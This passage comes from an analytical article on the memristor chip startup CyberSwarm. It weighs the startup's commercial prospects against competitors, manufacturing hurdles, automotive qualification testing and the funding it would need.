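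But the A800 was serving only one user. If it served 32 at once without slowing down and drew 400 watts, it would produce about 2,390 tokens a second at 0.17 joules each, the same as the FPGA. In practice, it would slow down somewhat. The FPGA's advantage is therefore believable for a robot that doesn't share its processor, but could largely disappear in a data centre. Some of the advantage also comes from the spiking model, since the two chips ran different networks.

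### Larger models and finished products

TetraMem has gone furthest towards a product among the companies described here. In May 2026, it announced that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made the MLX200 chip on a 22-nanometre process and that the first tests had succeeded. In October, TetraMem sent the finished design of a 12-nanometre successor, the MLX300, to the factory. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) gives the MLX300's efficiency as more than 50 to 80 TOPS/W, but this is a target. If the chip meets it, it will be two to four times as efficient as the SK hynix chip, partly because of newer manufacturing and 4-bit weights.

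The MLX300 holds up to 64 million weights, enough for many sound and image networks. A language model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, would need 16 chips. Repeatedly reloading one chip with different weights would bring back the data traffic that in-memory computing is supposed to avoid, and would wear out the memristors.

Language models are also difficult to run on memristors because they store new numbers for every token and compare them with later tokens, a mechanism called attention. A model that produces 50 tokens a second and keeps the numbers for the latest 1,000 would overwrite each number every 20 seconds. At that rate, a memristor that lasts a million cycles would wear out in about 230 days of continuous use, and one that lasts 500 cycles in under three hours.

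In *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025) therefore use gain cells, which store charge and are easy to rewrite, for this part of the work. Memristors could still hold the fixed weights, but the energy saving for the whole model depends on how much of the work they take over. If they handled the part that uses 80 per cent of a digital chip's energy, and did it with a tenth of the energy, the total would fall to 28 per cent of the original, a 3.6-fold reduction.

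Small analogue systems may keep more of their advantage because they can avoid converting signals to and from digital form. In March 2026, University of Michigan Engineering's *Memristor demonstrates use in fully analog hardware based neural network* described a bismuth selenide memristor in an all-analogue network that controlled a balance lever. This is much simpler than controlling a car, but many robots and drones need to control a motor using sensor signals, which doesn't require millions of weights.

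## What would it take to turn the money into a product?

CyberSwarm tells investors that it already has some customers. In its Capital Factory profile, it says that the Japanese car manufacturer it has counted as a paying customer since July 2025 has "a defined scale-up path". It also describes the healthcare and drone contracts as nearly final and mentions talks with a large British services company. It doesn't name any of these companies because the agreements are confidential. CyberSwarm offers references to investors who sign a non-disclosure agreement, so Falanga Invest Perton could have checked the claims before investing, but outsiders can't.

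A carmaker could be a "paying customer" by spending $50,000 on test boards and an engineer's time, or several million dollars on developing a chip for a future model. Neither would be an order for chips. If the claim is true, a large company found the technology interesting enough to spend money on, which is a good sign for a startup at the prototype stage but doesn't show that the chip met the carmaker's requirements.

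At least one Japanese carmaker is interested in this kind of hardware. Honda (2026) announced that it was exploring neuromorphic chips and would develop one with Mythic, an American company whose chips compute with analogue signals. This makes CyberSwarm's claim more plausible, but its customer may not be Honda, since Japan has several large carmakers.

Harold's report of early customer trials probably also relies on the company's word, since he was interviewing Raneti. Unlike a patent, a trial requires hardware that someone else can test. However, a customer can run a trial and then buy nothing, and no results from these trials are public.

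The most worrying detail in the profile is the plan to demonstrate the technology in ten industries "over the coming months". A heart monitor and a drone need different software, safety tests and salespeople. A small company would probably learn more from selling its chip in one industry than from demonstrating it in ten.

### Finding a factory

A prototype can contain a few devices that an engineer chose because they worked. To sell a product, CyberSwarm needs a factory to make millions of similar devices on every wafer, month after month. It therefore has to settle on one memristor material and one manufacturing recipe, then measure how much the devices vary between wafers and batches.

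Weebit Nano, an Israeli company listed on the Australian stock exchange, shows how long this can take. It develops resistive memory (ReRAM), which stores data in devices closely related to memristors, and licenses it to chipmakers. In Nenni's *2026 Outlook with Coby Hanoch of Weebit Nano* (2026), the company's chief executive says it had two engineers when he joined eight years earlier. It now has more than 60 employees and has shown working memory in four generations of silicon technology. Ordinary memory is also easier to make, because its cells don't have to store precise weights.

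Most chip startups hire an outside factory, called a foundry, to make their chips. Foundries have to be careful with new materials, which can contaminate equipment they use for other customers, and they need a reason to spend engineers' time on them. According to *Weebit lifts guidance after chip tape-outs & licence wins* (Tarre, 2026), strong demand has led foundries to concentrate on customers who already bring in revenue. This has delayed some of Weebit's new licences, even though Weebit had A$167 million in cash and Texas Instruments as a customer. Foundries would have less reason to make time for CyberSwarm.

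Mythic avoided much of this problem by choosing an old technology. Microchip's *Mythic® Selects memBrain™ Technology from Silicon Storage Technology®* (2026) describes the flash memory cells in Mythic's next chips. Each cell can store up to 8 bits and keep them for ten years at operating temperature. The ten largest foundries all license the underlying flash technology, and 150 billion units have shipped. The cells survive 100,000 write cycles, which is enough for fixed weights but not for constant learning.

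CyberSwarm might have made a similar choice, since Harold describes the company as using "a known technology". If that means a memristor a foundry already offers, CyberSwarm could save years of process development. But its early patents on GeTe and IGZO would then matter less, and competitors could buy the same device.

The next step is tape-out, when the company sends a finished chip design to the factory. The first tape-out rarely leads straight to a product. TetraMem, the memristor company whose approach is closest to CyberSwarm's, had made three test chips since 2018 and was preparing a fourth that was still mainly a proof of concept, according to Halfhill in *TetraMem Touts In-Memory DLA*. Cox (2026) reports in *Innatera's Pulsar Delivers Brain-Inspired Computing to Power-Constrained Edge AI Devices* that the Dutch company Innatera took seven years and six generations of silicon to develop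 its Pulsar chip. That averages about 14 months per generation.

### Tests, cars and software

Testing chips can take longer than making them. Two of Weebit's customers had taped out product designs by May 2026, and one already had a working prototype. They still expected 12 to 18 months of testing before mass production, according to Design & Reuse's *Two Weebit Nano product customers tape-out; one already demonstrating a functional prototype* (2026). If CyberSwarm taped out a product in mid-2027, the factory took four months, and testing took as long as Weebit's customers expected, mass production would start between late 2028 and spring 2029. A design error that required another tape-out could add a year.

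Cars take longer still. Carmakers usually expect chips to pass AEC-Q100, a set of stress tests from the Automotive Electronics Council. One of them typically runs 77 chips from each of three production batches for 1,000 hours at high temperature, and none may fail. If 1 per cent of all the chips were bad, the chance that 231 of them would all pass is:

0.99<sup>231</sup> ≈ 0.10

A pass therefore gives 90 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of chips would fail the test. The test is only a minimum, since carmakers want far lower failure rates and look for further evidence from production.

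The heat speeds up ageing, so that six weeks of testing can stand in for years on the road. Engineers estimate the speed-up with the Arrhenius equation:

speed-up = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1/T<sub>use</sub> − 1/T<sub>test</sub>)]

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, the temperatures are in kelvins, and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly heat accelerates a particular kind of failure. With an activation energy of 1 electronvolt, 1,000 hours at 150 °C equal almost 17 years at 85 °C, but with 0.7 electronvolts they equal less than four. Chipmakers have decades of such data for ordinary silicon, but CyberSwarm would have to measure the activation energy for a new memristor.

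Nenni reports that Weebit's memory has passed AEC-Q100 at 150 °C, so resistive devices can survive a hot engine compartment. A memristor that stores an analogue weight faces a stricter test because it can tolerate much less drift.

Learning on the chip would make approval harder. A carmaker tests a particular network and wants the cars it sells to behave like the ones it tested. If the weights change on the road, the test results gradually become out of date. CyberSwarm could limit learning to a small part of the network, or let the car return to its original weights when something goes wrong. Turning learning off in the first products would be easier, but the company would lose one of its main selling points.

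Customers also need software that fits a trained network onto the chip. For a memristor chip, it has to divide large layers among several grids, turn weights into conductances, avoid faulty devices and check how much accuracy the network loses. Mythic's tools reduce the precision of the weights and can retrain a network for its chip, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025). Innatera lets customers start from PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks. The start-up.ro article on CyberSwarm's round doesn't mention software, although customers might spend more time with it than with the hardware.

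### Silicon, glass or plastic

CyberSwarm designed its 2018 synapse array for displays, which factories build on glass or flexible plastic instead of silicon. This would avoid competing for space at busy silicon foundries, but the circuits would be slow. A transistor's top speed depends on its mobility (how easily electrons move through the material), its voltage and the distance the electrons have to cover:

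top frequency ≈ mobility × voltage ÷ (2π × length²)

Electron mobility in IGZO is typically about 10 cm²/Vs, compared with several hundred in a silicon transistor. An IGZO transistor 5 micrometres long and working at 5 volts has a top frequency of about 32 megahertz. Shortening it to 1 micrometre raises this to about 800 megahertz, but small transistors are harder to make on a large sheet of glass, and harder still on plastic that stretches and shrinks.

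A complete circuit is much slower than a single transistor because each signal has to pass through many transistors and charge the wires between them. In 2021, Arm and the British company PragmatIC presented a simple processor with metal-oxide transistors on plastic film. It ran at up to 29 kilohertz, about 100,000 times slower than a phone processor.

Low speed matters less for a crossbar because it does many multiplications at once. Even at 29 kilohertz, a 256-by-256 grid would do 1.9 billion multiplications a second. At 30 camera pictures a second, that is 63 million per picture, enough for a small image recognition network if the converters are fast enough. A self-driving car needs trillions of operations a second, so glass and plastic are better suited to medical patches, smart packaging and simple sensors.

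Silicon also fits far more synapses into a given area. The phone-sized array in the earlier example had room for about 4.2 million. With 65-nanometre features and a transistor in every cell, one square millimetre of silicon could in theory hold about 20 million, ignoring the space needed for converters and wiring.

Heat limits the choice of plastic. The GeTe treatment in CyberSwarm's patent needs at least 190 °C, which would deform ordinary polyester film. Polyimide, another plastic, can withstand that temperature but costs more. For the cars, aircraft and robots CyberSwarm is targeting, silicon with memristors on top is the most practical choice.

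### Four companies that are further along

Every company in the table uses analogue computing, brain-inspired designs or resistive memory, and has publicly shown more working hardware than CyberSwarm.

| Company | Approach | Money raised | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innatera | Spiking processors | About $55 million, if its latest round closed as planned | Selling chips |
| Mythic | Analogue computing in flash memory | Probably about $300 million | Developing new chips, including one with Honda |
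| POLYN | Analogue circuits with a fixed network | Unclear | Evaluation kits available, car chip taped out |
| Weebit Nano | Resistive memory for other companies' chips | A$102 million in the year to June 2026 | Customers testing their first chips |

Innatera has come closest to what CyberSwarm wants to do. In Harold's *Interview with Innatera CEO Sumeet Kumar*, Kumar says that the company began shipping production chips in 2025, had about 110 employees and was close to completing its Series B. Its Pulsar chip combines spiking circuits with a conventional processor and a digital AI accelerator. Flaherty's *Innatera claims world's first mass-market neuromorphic microcontroller for the sensor edge* reports that the manufacturer TSMC makes Pulsar on a standard 28-nanometre process and that it costs less than $5 in volume.

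In October 2026, Innatera announced that the chipmaker Analog Devices had built Pulsar into a robotic fingertip. Nexithon Technologies' *Innatera Put a 200-Neuron Brain in a Robot Finger* (2026) reports that a network of about 200 artificial neurons told paper, plastic, foam and wood apart with 98 per cent accuracy. Distinguishing four materials is an easy test, but the result shows that a neuromorphic chip can be useful without a large network. The article also describes a machinery monitor that uses 600 microwatts. Two lithium AA batteries, holding 9 watt-hours in total, would run it for about 20 months.

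Mythic shows how much money analogue computing can require. The company was founded in 2012. By May 2021 it had raised $165.2 million and was preparing for mass production, according to Vision Systems Design's *Mythic Raises $70 Million in Series C Funding* (2021). It ran out of cash in late 2022 and restarted the next year with $13 million. In December 2025 it raised another $125 million from investors including Honda.

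These sums come to just over $300 million, but SiliconANGLE puts Mythic's total at "more than $175 million" including the December round. That figure more likely excludes the December round, since $165.2 million and $13 million add up to $178.2 million.

Honda and Mythic aim to test their chip in vehicles in the late 2020s and start production in the early 2030s, according to Converge Digest. That is a long wait even with a carmaker's money and a mature memory cell. Mythic says the AI computers in future cars could perform more than 100,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS). At the 120 TOPS per watt Mythic is aiming for in its next chips, this would take about 830 watts, which would use a noticeable share of an electric car's battery unless later chips are much more efficient.

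POLYN builds a trained network directly into analogue circuits, much as CyberSwarm proposed in its 2018 application. POLYN's Eugene Zetserov reports in Semicon Leaders Asia's *The Race To Ultra Low Power AI Begins With POLYN Technology's NASP* (2026) that the company's working chip uses 35 microwatts and gives an answer in 20 microseconds. Multiplying the two gives 0.7 nanojoules per answer. That is very little energy, but the network is probably very small.

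The drawback is that every new application needs its own chip, so POLYN has chosen narrow tasks that rarely change, such as estimating a tyre's grip from its vibrations. In April 2026 it taped out a chip for this purpose. I-Connect007 lists it as an engineering chip, so it is probably for testing and not for sale. CyberSwarm's "general-purpose" chip would be more flexible, but POLYN can tell a customer exactly what its chip is for.

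As a listed company, Weebit publishes the most detailed accounts. In the year to June 2026 its revenue more than tripled to A$15.3 million, but it lost A$54.9 million, according to The Motley Fool's *Weebit Nano FY26* (2026). Most of the revenue came from licences and engineering work. Weebit will earn royalties only when customers sell chips, and Quartr's *Weebit Nano (WBT) H2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected start of mass production. A second customer has since begun testing its silicon, according to Design & Reuse's *Q1 FY27 Report*.

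Weebit launched a research programme on in-memory computing only in November 2026, according to Design & Reuse's *Weebit Nano launches Weebit Matrix™ In-Memory Compute Research Program*. Weebit's resistive memory has already passed automotive tests, but the company still treats computing inside that memory as research. CyberSwarm is trying to develop the device, the computer around it and the market for it at the same time.

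### What $5 million and $50 million bought

Innatera built its first processors with less than $5 million of investment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Innatera books $21M in funding for its ultra-low-power AI chips* (2024). CyberSwarm's $50 million is more than ten times that, but Innatera may not be a fair guide to what CyberSwarm will need, because it didn't have to invent a new electronic component and it started as a university spinout with years of research behind it. Innatera also needed the $21 million Series A to move towards large-scale production. The repeated testing, software and sales work that follow a first chip can cost much more than the chip itself.

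Ceremorphic, a chip company in California and India, is a cautionary counterexample. On paper, it was in a much stronger position when it announced a $50 million Series A in January 2022 than CyberSwarm is now. It already had more than 150 employees and over 100 patents, and its chief executive, Venkat Mattela, had previously founded the wireless chip company Redpine Signals, which sold its assets to Silicon Labs. Ceremorphic's founders supplied all of the $50 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Low-power AI computer chip startup Ceremorphic exits stealth with $50M funding* (2022).

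In October 2022 Ceremorphic taped out an AI chip on TSMC's advanced 5-nanometre process, HPCwire (2022) reported. In 2023 the company also began offering to design chips for other companies and opened a drug discovery division. Mattela had told Phani Raj of Telangana Today that the Indian centre would grow from 140 to 400 people by the end of 2024. By May 2026 the whole company had about 160 people.

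More than four years after a funding round the same size as CyberSwarm's, there is no public sign that Ceremorphic has shipped the AI chip that the round was meant to fund. YesPress' *Ceremorphic. The quiet bet on 5nm AI silicon* (2026) says the company's best evidence is still "a tapeout, not a shipping product". The profile isn't very reliable, since it wrongly implies that outside investors funded the round, but such a flattering profile would surely have mentioned a product on sale. Ceremorphic may have private customers, and its design services may earn good money.

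Ceremorphic aimed at supercomputers and chose one of the most expensive manufacturing processes, while Innatera made a small sensor chip on an older one. Goldman (2026) notes in *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst* that the most advanced AI chips can cost over $500 million to develop. CyberSwarm can't afford to compete with those, but it could develop a modest chip on an older process, provided that the memristors work.

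Weebit's spending gives a better idea of what the memristors alone might cost. Tarre reports research and development expenses of A$4.6 million for one quarter, or roughly US$12 million a year. If CyberSwarm spread its $50 million over four years, it would have about the same amount each year for everything, including software, sales and manufacturing. Salaries in Romania are lower than in many chip centres, but factories and design software are no cheaper for Romanian companies.

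### Competing for money and customers

A $50 million funding round stands out less than it once did. In the first quarter of 2026, 80 chip startups raised $8.4 billion, according to Semiconductor Engineering (2026). That is an average of $105 million, or about $73 million without the two largest rounds. Pau and Liu, in *FuriosaAI, Nuvacore, D-Matrix Join Chip Funding Spree*, describe venture capitalists as keener on chip startups than they had been in years. CyberSwarm's round is therefore weaker evidence that its technology is special than it would have been in a year when investors avoided hardware.

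When Neurophos, the light-based chip startup, closed its $110 million round in January 2026, it had already published plans for a pilot with a Norwegian data centre operator in 2027, its first complete systems in early 2028 and larger production later that year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip startup Neurophos gets $110M to replace electrons with photons* (2026). Neurophos thus expects to take nearly three years to get from funding to larger production with more than twice CyberSwarm's money, although a data centre system is a bigger project.

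Normal Computing's $50 million round is only partly comparable to CyberSwarm's, because Normal will spend it mainly on its chip design software, which more than half of the ten largest chipmakers already use, according to Goldman. Income from that software can help fund its experimental processor. CyberSwarm has no known business of that kind to support it if its chip is late.

The closest match to CyberSwarm is probably Efficient Computer, an American startup that raised a $60 million Series A in the same quarter. It also promises a general-purpose chip that saves energy by moving less data. Its investors include the venture arms of Toyota and the defence company RTX, and CyberSwarm is aiming at both the car and defence industries. But Efficient Computer's processor is digital, so it doesn't have to deal with drifting conductances or an unfamiliar material, and programmers can use common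 languages.

Other digital companies are larger. Axelera AI, which does in-memory computing with ordinary digital memory, has raised over $450 million in total and has more than 500 customers, according to the European Innovation Council's *Congratulations to Axelera AI, securing more than €200 million funding* (2026). In September, Dotson (2026) reported in *Physical AI custom chip startup SiMa.ai raises $150M at $1.45B valuation* that SiMa.ai, which makes chips for robots and other machines, had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion.

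Smaller digital startups can also move quickly. The German company Ubitium, founded in 2024, already had a working chip made with Samsung's 8-nanometre process when it announced a $14 million round in October 2026. That round brought its seed funding to $18 million, so it had previously raised only about $4 million, apart from any grants. It plans to offer evaluation units of a larger chip in 2027, according to *Ubitium's $14M Bet* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026).

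CyberSwarm's chip will have to beat the digital chips on sale when it arrives, not today's. If it uses a tenth of the energy of current rivals, and digital chips double their efficiency every two years, its advantage would shrink to 2.5-fold after four years. Some customers would still want it, but others would prefer a less efficient chip that their engineers already know how to use.

How much the saving is worth depends on what else uses the battery. A drone that needs 150 watts for its motors and 10 watts for its processor would fly only about 6 per cent longer if the processor needed 1 watt. A sensor that uses 1 milliwatt, 0.9 of it for AI, would run more than five times as long after the same tenfold cut. Innatera and POLYN both started with sensors, where a buyer can easily see the benefit and a small network is often enough. CyberSwarm could reach its first sales sooner by starting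 with sensors too, rather than with cars or drones.
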